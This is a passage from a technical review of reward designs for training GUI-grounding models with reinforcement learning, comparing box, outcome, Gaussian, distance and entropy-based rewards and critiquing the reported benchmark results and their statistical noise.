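where p̂ is the share of rollouts in the group that match the recorded action, and λ₀ and κ are constants. The idea is that a mismatch is more likely to be a real error when most of the group matches. With both constants at 0.5 and one match in eight, λ is 0.56 and the advantage of each mismatch shrinks from −0.38 to −0.21.

The models were trained on 40,000 steps from existing phone and web tasks, with boxes drawn by a larger model. On AndroidWorld, a test of tasks in live phone apps, the 3-billion-parameter model completed 25.2% of tasks with the KL penalty and 21.7% without it. Across saved versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy on recorded steps correlated with success in live apps at 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, scaling the negative advantages raised success from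 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld and from 22.2% to 24.4% on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of web tasks.

These differences are small. The AndroidWorld scores are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, so each 3.5-point gain amounts to four extra tasks. Adding the KL penalty also produced a four-task gain in a second pair of runs that skipped an earlier training stage, which makes its effect somewhat more credible.

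A better grounding score also doesn't guarantee a better agent. When the developers added 20,000 grounding examples to the 4-billion-parameter model's training, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 54.3% to 61.4%, but its accuracy on steps from longer web tasks fell from 49.1% to 43.9%.

### Training with an outcome reward

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the missing credit matters for single clicks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Gitea screens with three rewards:

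- The box reward is the ordinary box rule.
- The outcome reward also gives 1 for a click inside the box of any element that the outcome map shows to be equivalent.
- The GUI-Libra version uses the box rule with the KL penalty and the scaled negative advantages.

The outcome reward looks up each click in the map because executing every rollout would be slow. On 14,727 test clicks, the lookup agreed with actual execution 98.6% of the time.

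After filtering out the easiest items, Yuan and colleagues had 1,589 left for training, of which 313 had at least one equivalent element. Each run went through all of the training items twice with eight rollouts per item, or about 25,400 rollouts, and took about an hour on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. The outcome reward also needed the maps, and building them for the 94 Gitea pages took roughly 94,000 executed clicks.

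They trained three models with each reward, changing only the random seed. They tested all nine on unseen Gitea page layouts, Oscar, ScreenSpot-v2 and Mind2Web, a dataset of saved web pages. They scored clicks by outcome on Gitea and Oscar, and by box on the other two. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the range across seeds in parentheses.

| Test | Untrained model | Box reward | Outcome reward | GUI-Libra version |
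|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | 78.4 | 85.2 (85.2–85.3) | 85.0 (84.6–85.5) | 84.8 (84.5–85.3) |
| Oscar | 91.0 | 89.6 (89.4–89.9) | 89.7 (89.3–90.2) | 90.0 (89.8–90.2) |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 75.0 | 80.5 (80.0–81.3) | 80.4 (78.8–81.4) | 80.9 (80.5–81.2) |
| Mind2Web | 83.7 | 86.5 (86.4–86.6) | 86.7 (86.6–86.9) | 86.7 (86.2–87.0) |

On average, the outcome and box rewards led to scores within a quarter of a point of each other on every test. The GUI-Libra version stayed within half a point of the box reward. All three rewards improved the model on three of the tests and made it about a point worse on the shop test.

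Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that there was almost nothing left to gain. The box and outcome rewards differ only on the fifth of training items that have an equivalent element. On 96 test items with several matching elements that led to the same outcome, the untrained model already achieved the intended outcome 92% of the time, and every trained model achieved it 100% of the time. Yet the trained models chose the annotated copy only 27 to 29% of the time. The box reward penalized the other copies during training, but apparently without a consistent pattern that the policy could learn, so the errors averaged out.

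Yuan and colleagues call this a "ceiling of the test" and not proof that an outcome reward can never help. They note that larger models or longer training might benefit more. Their model had 3 billion parameters, and they trained it for about 400 updates, using LoRA to update only a small set of added parameters.

The result is even weaker evidence about GUI-Libra's method. Yuan and colleagues set both scaling constants to 0.5 because they found no published values, and *GUI-Libra* describes the scaling as sensitive to these settings. The two sets of findings are compatible, because an instruction to click a named element allows far fewer valid choices than a task with many steps.

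### How large a difference has to be

Yuan and colleagues trained models with several seeds, and the better reward depended on the seed. On ScreenSpot-v2, the outcome reward beat the box reward by 1.42 points with the first seed (p = 0.03) and lost by 1.42 points with the third (p = 0.02). Both differences were statistically significant, so they could have reported a clear winner if they had trained only one model per reward. But these tests show only that two particular models differ, not that their rewards caused the difference.

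Several effects of about this size can influence a comparison on ScreenSpot-v2:

| Source of difference | Size (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed, box reward | range of 1.3 |
| Random seed, outcome reward | range of 2.6 |
| Choice of test items, two larger models | ±1.26 to ±1.54 |
| Good clicks that the box rule rejects | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Median gap between a new model and the best earlier one | 1.15 |

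The uncertainty from the choice of test items depends on how often two models disagree. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of n items, and their scores are close, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{d/n}$$

GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B disagree in this way on 8.0% of the 1,272 items, which gives a margin of error of about ±1.55 points. Narrowing it to ±1.15 points would take about 2,300 items.

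The nine trained models' ScreenSpot-v2 scores vary around the average for their reward with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, which is a rough estimate of the noise from seeds. With that much noise, two runs with equally good rewards would differ by 1.15 points or more almost 40% of the time. Narrowing the 95% interval for the difference to ±1.15 points would take about six runs of each reward.

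Other tests and training methods may be less noisy. The same models varied by about a point or less on the other three tests. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter grounding model with three seeds and found a range of only 0.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. They also tested one finished model three times and got the same score each time, so the variation came entirely from training. But none of the 29 papers that Yuan and colleagues reviewed reports how much ScreenSpot-v2 scores vary between runs.

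More seeds and more test items reduce noise, but they don't remove the error from the box rule. If one reward trains a model to choose the annotated copy of a link more often, that model will score higher without being more useful. In the first-seed comparison, correcting for good clicks outside the box cut the outcome reward's lead from 1.42 to 0.70 points.

A single run can still reveal a large effect. The improvement of more than five points on ScreenSpot-v2 from training the 3-billion-parameter model with any of the three rewards was clear from three seeds, and GUI-R1's ten-point lead over supervised fine-tuning on ScreenSpot-Pro is also well beyond this noise. The 0.7-point difference between the box rule and the 80-pixel reward in Kang and colleagues' comparison is nine clicks out of 1,272, too few to rank the two. The gains from VISTA's method are also small, but they appeared with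 all four base models, which is better evidence than a gain with any one of them.

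## The Gaussian reward of GUI-G²

The box rule gives every miss the same score, however close it is. The GUI-G² reward instead grades every click by its distance from the target's center, inside or outside the box. *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 with this reward and 87.4% with the box rule. The method is one of the survey's two examples of a learned reward, although the reward's formula stays the same throughout training.

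### Two terms and one constant

The policy outputs a box and clicks its center. The reward represents each box as a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill that peaks at the center of the box. The hill's spread in each direction is a standard deviation σ, which depends on the box's width w and height h:

$$\sigma_x = \alpha w, \qquad \sigma_y = \alpha h$$

The constant α is 0.5 in the main experiments, so each edge of the box lies one standard deviation from the center.

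The point term measures how high up the target's hill the click lands. For a click that is Δx and Δy away from the target's center, it is

$$R_{\text{point}} = e^{-\Delta x^2/(2\sigma_x^2)}\; e^{-\Delta y^2/(2\sigma_y^2)}$$

It equals 1 at the center and about 0.61 at the middle of an edge, whatever the size of the element.

The coverage term compares the hill of the predicted box with the hill of the annotated one. It uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of overlap between two distributions p and q:

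$$BC(p,q) = \int \sqrt{p(\mathbf{x})\,q(\mathbf{x})}\,d\mathbf{x}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. For two Gaussians the integral has an exact solution:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{8}\,\Delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\right)\left(\frac{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_p\,\det\Sigma_g}}{\det\Sigma}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here Δ is the offset between the two centers. Σₚ and Σ_g hold the squared standard deviations of the predicted and annotated boxes, and Σ is their average. The first factor falls as the centers move apart, and the second falls as the boxes differ in size or shape.

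The coverage term adds an incentive to predict the element's outline correctly. Tang and colleagues justify the term by noting that users can click anywhere inside an element. But it also peaks when the centers coincide, so the reward still depends on where in the box a click lands.

The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \nu R_{\text{point}} + \gamma R_{\text{coverage}}$$

Both weights are 1, so a perfect answer scores 2. Only their ratio matters, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

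For square boxes and α = 0.5, the formulas become much simpler. If the predicted box has side s, the true box has side t and their centers are d pixels apart, then

$$R_{\text{point}} = e^{-2d^2/t^2}, \qquad R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{2st}{s^2+t^2}\,e^{-d^2/(s^2+t^2)}$$

### An icon and a banner

A 20 × 20 pixel icon has a σ of 10 pixels in both directions. An 800 × 200 pixel banner has a σ of 400 pixels horizontally and 100 vertically. The table shows the reward at several distances from the center, with the coverage term calculated for a predicted box of the correct size.

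| Distance (pixels) | Icon, point term | Icon, coverage term | Banner, point term, horizontal offset | Banner, point term, vertical offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻²² | 0.88 | 0.14 |

An error of 200 pixels along the banner reduces the reward as much as an error of five pixels on the icon. A fixed σ shared by both elements could not do this. With σ = 10 pixels for every element, a click 100 pixels from the banner's center would score almost nothing, even though the click is correct.

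The formula gives partial credit to a click near the target. This makes sense if the policy has found the right element but aimed badly, and less sense if it has chosen the wrong one. Suppose the calendar's Month button is as wide as the Week button beside it, and the policy draws a perfect box around Month when the instruction asks for Week. The point term is 0.14 and the coverage term is 0.61, so the answer receives 0.74 out of 2 even though it would open the wrong view. An equally wrong button across the screen would receive almost nothing.

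Choosing the wrong element appears to be the more common problem. Of the failures that Tang and colleagues examined on ScreenSpot-v2, 63 involved icons and 19 involved text. They conclude that the remaining errors come mainly from misunderstanding symbols, and less from imprecise aim.

### Guidance from any distance

Tang and colleagues say the reward lets a model "learn from predictions at any distance from targets". This is nearly true for large elements. For the icon, the reward 200 pixels away is so small that the claim depends on how the software handles tiny numbers.

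GRPO software often adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as Li Chen and colleagues do. Reward differences far below this constant then have almost no effect. Without it, GRPO in exact arithmetic would scale even a difference of 10⁻⁸⁷ up to a full advantage. If the constant is 0.0001, the icon's point term drops below it 43 pixels from the center, and the coverage term of a correctly sized box drops below it at 86 pixels. If all eight rollouts put icon-sized boxes more than 86 pixels from the center, the policy learns almost nothing from the group, much like an all-miss group under the box rule.

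The coverage term can reach farther if the policy predicts a larger box. The table gives the term's value for the same icon and several square predictions.

| Side of predicted box (pixels) | Centered on the icon | Centered 200 pixels away |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.008 |
| 280 | 0.14 | 0.086 |
| 600 | 0.07 | 0.060 |

For a distant guess, the best side length for the predicted box is about 1.4 times the distance to the target. At that size the coverage term is roughly 0.86 t/d, so it falls in inverse proportion to distance instead of dropping quickly to near zero.

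Coverage does reward a large box for moving closer to the icon: a 280-pixel box's coverage rises from 0.086 at 200 pixels away to 0.125 at 100. However, differences in box size can outweigh differences in distance. A 20-pixel box only 60 pixels away scores 0.011, well below the 280-pixel box's 0.086 at 200 pixels. If both appear in a group of misses, training favors the larger box, even though it is more than three times as far away.

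This incentive fades as the policy improves, because the correct size scores highest once the center is right. It is therefore less harmful than the box growth Zhou and colleagues saw with a plain IoU reward.

The experimental evidence for long-range guidance is a chart of ten ScreenSpot-v2 items that the model initially got wrong. Every 200 training steps, Tang and colleagues measured the average distance from eight sampled answers to the target's center. It fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels with the Gaussian reward, but fluctuated between 200 and 400 pixels with rewards of 0 or 1. A few very bad answers can dominate such an average. The items also come from a test set, so the chart shows that training on other screens carried over to these, which could happen even if the policy had learned only from near misses.

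Without the coverage term, the point term still achieved 92.1%, even though it has the shorter reach of the two, about two element widths. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from clicks that were already close to the target.

### Near misses that outscore hits

The Gaussian reward also gives some misses a higher score than some hits. On the 20-pixel icon, a click nine pixels right of center and nine below is a hit, and with a correctly sized box it scores 0.44 + 0.82 = 1.26. A click 11 pixels right of center misses the icon but scores 0.55 + 0.86 = 1.41.

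This happens because the target is a rectangle, but the points with equal reward form ellipses. The ellipse that just touches all four edges leaves out the corners, which make up 1 − π/4, or about 21%, of the box. For a correctly sized prediction, a hit in any of these corner areas scores lower than a miss just beyond the middle of an edge. This is true for every rectangle and every value of α.

Suppose a group contains the corner hit above and seven copies of the near miss. The hit receives an advantage of −2.65 and each miss receives +0.38, so GRPO makes the hit less likely. Such a group is an extreme case, and a policy that follows the reward all the way to the center will end up inside the box, but this error can't occur under the box rule.

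### What the experiments found

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight A100 GPUs for one pass through about 100,000 examples from four existing datasets of phone, desktop and web screens. At eight rollouts per example, training used roughly 800,000 rollouts. Computing the reward requires no extra model, so scoring a rollout takes almost no compute.

Like the box rule, the Gaussian needs one annotated box per example, but it makes more use of the annotation. If a box is too wide on one side, the box rule still accepts every click on the real target, but the Gaussian's peak shifts away from the target. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) reports a related problem when training on pseudo-labels, which are target locations that the model guesses itself. A distance-based dense reward ended at 85.2%, compared with 88.9% for a binary one.

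The table shows how variants of the reward performed on ScreenSpot-v2, next to the untrained model.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 88.8 |
| 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | 85.8 |
| Box rule plus the IoU reward | 86.5 |
| Box rule | 87.4 |
| Gaussian with the same σ for all elements | 87.8 |
| Gaussian inside the box, 0 outside | 88.4 |
| Coverage term only | 90.2 |
| Point term only | 92.1 |
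| Full Gaussian reward | 93.3 |

The inside-only variant rewards hits by how central they are and gives no reward for misses. It gained only one point over the box rule. Extending the same formula beyond the box added another 4.9 points, so credit for near misses seems to matter much more than a preference for central hits.

However, the box-rule baseline is suspiciously weak. Training with the box rule apparently harmed the model, which scored 1.4 points lower than the untrained model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the same rule raised a smaller model's score by more than five points. Kang and colleagues reached 91.9% with the box rule on the same 7-billion-parameter base model, using only 5,200 examples. GUI-G² beats that result by 1.4 points, compared with 5.9 points over its own box-rule baseline.

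An experiment with random rewards raises the same doubt. Tang and colleagues rewarded each rollout with a random number between 0 and 1, and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.9% over 3,000 steps. The model was still half a point better than the one trained with the box rule. The decline shows that noise doesn't improve grounding, but the comparison suggests that something other than the reward, such as the training settings or the prompt, held the box-rule model back.

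The prompt can have an effect of this size. When the team asked the model to reason in writing before answering, accuracy with the full Gaussian reward dropped from 93.3% to 88.7%.

*GUI-G²* reports a 24.7% improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro over UI-TARS-72B, a model with about ten times as many parameters. This is a relative gain; the scores are 47.5% and 38.1%, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. The version published at AAAI (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the lead as 10.8%, which matches neither calculation.

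The comparison with UI-TARS-72B is weak evidence about the reward, because the two models differ in size, data and training method. GUI-G² scores far higher than its base model, which scores 26.8% in the same table. But SE-GUI, whose reward uses distance to the target, reached 47.3%.

The lead over UI-TARS-72B also comes mostly from text. GUI-G² is ahead by 13.8 points on text targets (64.7% to 50.9%) but only 2.0 points on icons (19.6% to 17.6%). Hu and colleagues describe the tighter reward for small elements as critical on high-resolution screens. The low icon score doesn't disprove this, because icons may be hard to recognize as well as small, but the model trained with this reward still misses about 80% of them.

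### The same setting with two different scores

Tang and colleagues compared several rules for deriving σ from the element's size, three of which they label 1σ, 2σ and 3σ.

| Setting | σ as a multiple of width and height | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 93.3 |
| "1σ" | 0.5 | 91.43 |
| "2σ" | 2 | 92.92 |
| "3σ" | 3 | 92.22 |
| Fixed σ | none | 87.8 |

The main method and the 1σ setting use the same σ, but their scores differ by almost two points. The paper calls the 1σ setting "overly restrictive" but presents α = 0.5 as the optimum. The AAAI version repeats the definitions and the scores.

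The paper may describe one of the settings incorrectly, and the labels are odd in any case. In the 1σ setting, the edge of the box lies one standard deviation from the center. In a 2σ setting, the edge should then lie two standard deviations away, which requires σ to be a quarter of the box's width instead of twice the width.

If the description is right, Tang and colleagues trained with the same reward twice and got results 1.9 points apart. That would be plausible, since Yuan and colleagues found that changing the seed alone can move scores on this benchmark by a similar amount. It would also make several of the paper's smaller comparisons uninformative, because the differences they report are smaller than the gap between the two results for α = 0.5. Removing the coverage term lowered the score by 1.2 points. Weighting the two terms 4 to 1 lowered it by 1.1 points when the point term got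 the higher weight and by 1.5 when the coverage term did.

GUI-G² also chose α on ScreenSpot-v2 itself. The best of several noisy results on a benchmark tends to overstate how well the chosen setting would do on new data.

The mathematics gives another reason to expect little difference between the wider settings. When σ is much larger than the distance to the target, the point term is approximately

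$$R_{\text{point}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\left[\frac{\Delta x^2}{w^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{h^2}\right]$$

GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, which almost cancels α for clicks close to the target, so α = 2 and α = 3 produce nearly the same advantages from this term. The loss of 5.5 points with a fixed σ is much larger and better evidence that σ should depend on the size of the element.

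### Whether a size-dependent formula is learned

Hu and colleagues count GUI-G² as both a rule-based and a learned reward. They call it learned because σ grows with the size of the element and can therefore be treated as a "geometry-conditioned function rather than a fixed hyperparameter".

That reason doesn't satisfy their own definition, which requires training to adjust the reward's parameters alongside the policy. Training doesn't optimize GUI-G²'s parameters, α and the two weights. The formula multiplies α by the width and height of the annotated box to get σ. Tang and colleagues chose α by comparing finished models and kept it constant during training, so a click 11 pixels from the icon's center gets a point term of 0.55 throughout.

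Comparing α values fits a number to data, but if that counted as learning, almost every reward in this field would be learned. Luo and colleagues chose the weight of their format score by comparing trained models, and Kang and colleagues chose between four rewards in the same way.

The tolerance in GUI-G² scales with the element, as it does in the hand-written box rule, which allows only a few pixels of error on an icon and hundreds on a banner. This dependence on geometry therefore doesn't make GUI-G² a learned reward.

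Human data influenced the design. Tang and colleagues plotted clicks from Android in the Wild, a dataset of people using phones, and found that they form an approximately Gaussian cluster around the target, with a mean of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.429. A reward fitted to these clicks would be closer to a learned reward, but the team used them only to justify the bell shape. The reward uses a value of 0.5, which doesn't match the measured 0.429 even if that figure is a fraction of element width.

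The analogy with human clicks is also limited. People scatter their clicks partly because hands are imprecise, but software clicks exactly at the coordinates the model outputs. A button normally responds the same way at its edge as at its center. The better reason to aim at the center is that it leaves room for error in the model's next prediction.

Other developers classify such formulas as rules. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) presents a close relative under "verifiable rewards":

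$$R = \exp\left(-\left[\left(\frac{\Delta x}{\tau_x}\right)^4 + \left(\frac{\Delta y}{\tau_y}\right)^4\right]\right)$$

The fourth power makes the score curve flatter near the center and steeper toward the edges, which brings it closer to the box rule. With a tolerance τ of 10 pixels, the score is 0.94 at 5 pixels from the center and 0.23 at 11 pixels, compared with 0.88 and 0.55 for the Gaussian.

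GUI-G² computes its reward from screen geometry and uses no trained reward model. Its results can therefore support the claim that screen geometry is a useful training signal, but not the claim that a model trained to judge clicks would do better than a rule.

### How GUI-C² and WinDOM reuse the shape

Later projects have kept parts of the formula. *GUI-AC* (2026) uses both terms to train agents on a sequence of changing interfaces. GUI-C² and WinDOM each keep only one bell-shaped term, and use it in ways that rank hits and misses differently.

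Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C²*, train a model that can zoom in on part of the screenshot before it clicks. Their click reward adds a Gaussian to the box rule:

$$R_{\text{click}} = 0.6\,R_{\text{hit}} + 0.4\exp\left(-2\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

The paper's appendix defines d as the distance to the nearest edge of the box, so d is zero everywhere inside the box. If the click reward uses the same definition, every hit scores 1 and no miss can score more than 0.4. This would remove the corner problem of GUI-G² and still give near misses partial credit.

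The full reward is 0.6 times the click score, plus 0.3 times the IoU of the predicted box and 0.1 for correct format. Among correctly formatted answers, hits still score higher than misses, because before the format score is added, a hit gets at least 0.6 and a miss with a perfect box gets at most 0.54. Li and colleagues also subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation, which avoids magnifying tiny differences in reward.

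The resulting 3-billion-parameter model trained on 4,624 examples for about 17 hours on four H20 GPUs and scores 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4,824 examples for 26 hours and scores 50.8%. No experiment compares the click reward with and without its Gaussian part, but removing the zoom cut the smaller model's score to 37.0%.

That figure allows a rough comparison of three models that start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and answer without zooming.

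| Model | Reward | Training examples | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-C²-3B without zoom | Box rule, Gaussian and IoU | 4,624 | 37.0 |
| GUI-G1-3B | Box rule, IoU and box size | 17,000 | 37.1 |
| GUI-G²-3B | Gaussian point and coverage terms | about 100,000 | 37.8 |

The scores are within a point of each other, although GUI-G² used more than 20 times as many examples as GUI-C². The projects also differ in how they selected data and weighted hard examples, so this isn't a controlled test. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that the full Gaussian reward needs fewer examples.

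In WinDOM, Li Chen and colleagues use the point term with σ equal to half the box's width and height, as in GUI-G² with α = 0.5. They add 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and leave out the coverage term. They cite GUI-G1 for the reward's shape, but the reward Zhou and colleagues describe there has no Gaussian.

WinDOM avoids human box annotation by taking screenshots of a browser-based imitation of Windows 11 and reading each element's box from the page code. A language model wrote the instructions. A person checked 19 of the 54,425 examples in the full collection. Reinforcement learning used 8,000 training examples and ran on a single GPU.

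The reward Li Chen and colleagues propose uses no learned model, but it isn't the point-in-box check they describe, because the formula never checks whether the click is in the box. A hit at the very corner scores only 0.47, while a miss can score up to about 0.71 by their own calculation.

GUI-G² uses a dense Gaussian reward so that rewards still differ within groups where most clicks hit the target. This works only if the clicks differ. After long supervised training, the policy gave nearly the same coordinates in all eight rollouts of a group, so more groups had no variation in reward.

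The best WinDOM model scored 55.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 52.2% for its 2-billion-parameter base. Supervised training on answers from a larger model achieved most of that gain alone, reaching 54.7%. On ScreenSpot-v2, the best supervised model scored 89.5% and the reinforcement-learning model 88.8%. Li Chen and colleagues did not train a version with the plain box rule, so their results don't show whether the Gaussian helped.

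## Rewards based on distance to the target

A reward can also use the distance between the click and the target's center without scaling it to the element's size. SE-GUI, a 2025 model from Nankai University and the phone maker vivo, adds such a distance term to the box rule. It scores almost the same as GUI-G² on ScreenSpot-Pro, although it was trained on 3,018 examples and GUI-G² on about 100,000. Two other projects got their best results with the plain box rule, but neither tested a reward like SE-GUI's.

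### SE-GUI's reward

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, express positions as fractions of the screen's width and height. They measure the distance d from the click to the center of the annotated box and divide it by d_max, the distance from that center to the farthest corner of the screen:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \left(1 - \dfrac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^2 & \text{inside the box} \\[2ex] \left(1 - \dfrac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^2 & \text{outside the box} \end{cases}$$

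The total score doubles this reward and adds a format score.

Suppose the calendar's Week button is on a screen 1,920 pixels wide and d_max is 1.1. A click at the button's center scores 2, and one just inside its right edge scores 1.98. A click at x = 1,253, on the Month button, scores 0.97, and one near the left edge of the screen scores about 0.2. Every hit scores above 1 and no miss does, so a near miss can't outscore a hit, as it can with GUI-G².

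SE-GUI's distance term also gives a useful signal far from the target. For a 20-pixel icon, the GUI-G² point term is practically zero at 200 pixels. SE-GUI's reward there is 0.82, and moving ten pixels closer adds 0.009, which is small but enough for GRPO to use. Unlike the GUI-G² reward, however, the distance term ignores the element's size, which affects only whether a prediction earns the extra point for a hit.

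Misses can get a positive advantage. In a group with one hit rewarded 2, three near misses rewarded 0.97 and four distant misses rewarded 0.2, the hit gets an advantage of +2.13, the near misses +0.43 and the distant misses −0.85. Under the box rule, all seven misses would get −0.38. SE-GUI thus makes clicks on the Month button more likely, which helps only if they lead the model toward clicking the Week button.

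### Filtering by attention

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues selected the 3,018 examples from about 300,000 in three public datasets. They first used a language model to remove unclear instructions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to recognize badly placed boxes, using boxes from 100,000 web pages as good examples and randomly placed boxes as bad ones. Finally, they ran the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight times on each remaining item and dropped those it always got right.

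A further filter operates during training, which runs in stages. After each stage, the latest model produces an attention map for every training item, showing which parts of the screenshot influenced its answer most. The item counts in the next stage only if the map passes two tests:

- Attention exceeds 0.2 somewhere inside the annotated box.
- Average attention inside the box is higher than average attention over the whole screenshot.

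If either test fails, the item's loss is set to zero, so the item has no effect on the policy. The reasoning is that an item the model can't look at correctly would give it misleading guidance.

Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 40.0% after the first stage to about 43% after the second and 46.6% after the third, then leveled off, with the final model reaching 47.3%. Each stage also adds training, so the comparison between stages doesn't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of more training.

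This filter partly works against the purpose of a long-range reward, because it removes the items where the model attends to the wrong place, which is where guidance from far away would be most useful. The filter is also the part of SE-GUI closest to the survey's definition of a learned reward, since it changes along with the policy while the reward formula stays fixed.

### How much the distance term added

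Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared the distance reward with a binary one on filtered and unfiltered data, before adding the attention filter. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro in percent.

| Software | Unfiltered, binary | Unfiltered, distance | Filtered, binary | Filtered, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided design (CAD) | 14.6 | 20.3 | 14.8 | 36.4 |
| Development | 26.4 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 34.5 |
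| Creative | 28.6 | 26.1 | 35.8 | 32.3 |
| Scientific | 40.1 | 38.2 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| Office | 42.6 | 54.3 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| Operating systems | 14.3 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| Reported average | 27.1 | 31.3 | 35.8 | 40.0 |

The distance reward added 4.2 points in both cases, which is better evidence than a single comparison. Filtering the data added about twice as much, 8.7 points with either reward.

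On filtered data, most of the benefit of the distance reward came from CAD programs, where accuracy rose by 21.6 points. The average gain over the other five categories was about 1.5 points. Accuracy on creative and scientific software fell with the distance reward in both comparisons.

The filtered data may also favor the distance reward. The difficulty filter removed items that the base model always hit but kept those it always missed, which are of little use for training with the box rule.

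### Two versions of the formula

The formula in the SE-GUI paper doesn't match the released code. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, found that the code moves the square inside the subtraction and sets the distance term to zero if d exceeds 1:

$$1 - \left(\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^2 \quad \text{instead of} \quad \left(1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^2$$

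They used the code's version in their own experiments because it produced the published models. The two versions treat near misses very differently.

| Distance as a share of d_max | Paper | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.9999 |
| 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| 0.10 | 0.810 | 0.990 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

The paper's formula is steepest near the target, while the code's is almost flat there. Suppose a group has four misses at a distance of 0.01, three at 0.05 and one at 0.5. The paper's formula gives the misses at 0.01 an advantage of +0.52 and those at 0.05 an advantage of +0.18. The code's formula gives them +0.39 and +0.36. Both formulas strongly discourage the distant click, but in such a group the code's does little to move the near misses closer to the target.

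If the code also produced the ablation results, the 4.2-point gain is stronger evidence for a reward that mainly discourages distant clicks than for the reward described in the paper.

### SE-GUI and GUI-G²

GUI-G² scores 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 and SE-GUI scores 90.3%. On ScreenSpot-Pro they score 47.5% and 47.3%, a difference of about three clicks out of 1,581. Both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but SE-GUI was trained for ten passes over its 3,018 filtered examples, while GUI-G² was trained for one pass over a much larger set. GUI-G² also outputs a box instead of a point and doesn't use an attention filter.

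Part of the 3.0-point gap on ScreenSpot-v2 may come from the test setup. The SE-GUI paper reports 86.5% for the untrained base model on this benchmark, while the GUI-G² paper reports 88.8%. SE-GUI gained 3.8 points over its baseline and GUI-G² gained 4.5. The 0.7-point difference between those gains is well within the range that changing the random seed can produce.

The ScreenSpot-Pro results also don't show a clear benefit from scaling the reward to the size of the element. GUI-G²'s tighter tolerance on small targets should help most with icons, but GUI-G² scores 19.6% on them, while SE-GUI, whose distance term ignores element size, scores 21.0%. On text, GUI-G² leads by 64.7% to 63.5%. The two projects differ in many other ways, so these results don't prove that size is irrelevant.

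### Location Preference Optimization

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, multiply a distance score by a measure of how much visual detail surrounds the click. LPO stands for Location Preference Optimization. The method divides the screenshot into small windows and calculates the entropy H of each from its pixel intensities:

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here p_b is the share of the window's pixels in intensity range b. A blank area has an entropy near zero, and a window full of text or icons has a high one. For a click at distance D from the target point, the reward is

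$$R = \frac{H_{\text{click}}}{H_{\max}} \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{1000}\right)$$

H_max is the highest entropy of any window on the screen. D is measured in pixels after the screenshot's longer side is resized to 1,000. The reward is zero if the model chooses the wrong type of action.

This reward needs only a target point instead of a box, but it doesn't depend on whether the click lands inside the target. The entropy factor doesn't depend on the instruction either. If the correct button is plain and its window has half the maximum entropy, a perfect click scores 0.5, while a click 300 pixels away in the highest-entropy window on the screen scores 0.7. A 1% difference in entropy can outweigh ten pixels of distance.

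Hu, Xia and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each reward, so the comparison is well controlled in that respect. The model scored 89.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 after supervised training. Further training with the rewards from UI-R1 and GUI-R1 lowered that to 88.2% and 88.7%, while LPO raised it to 90.5%, a gain of about 13 correct clicks.

The table shows what each factor contributed on Mind2Web tasks. It gives the percentage of steps completed correctly in three test sets, one each for new tasks, new websites and new types of website.

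| Reward | New tasks | New websites | New types of website |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised training) | 38.2 | 38.4 | 40.7 |
| GUI-R1 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| Distance only | 46.4 | 44.1 | 47.6 |
| Entropy only | 42.3 | 40.9 | 45.6 |
| LPO | 49.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |

The distance score alone performed about as well as GUI-R1's rule-based reward. LPO did better only when the entropy factor was added, so these results don't show that distance is a better signal than a box. LPO also used the most compute of the methods compared, about 300 hours of H100 time versus about 220 for GUI-R1's reward.

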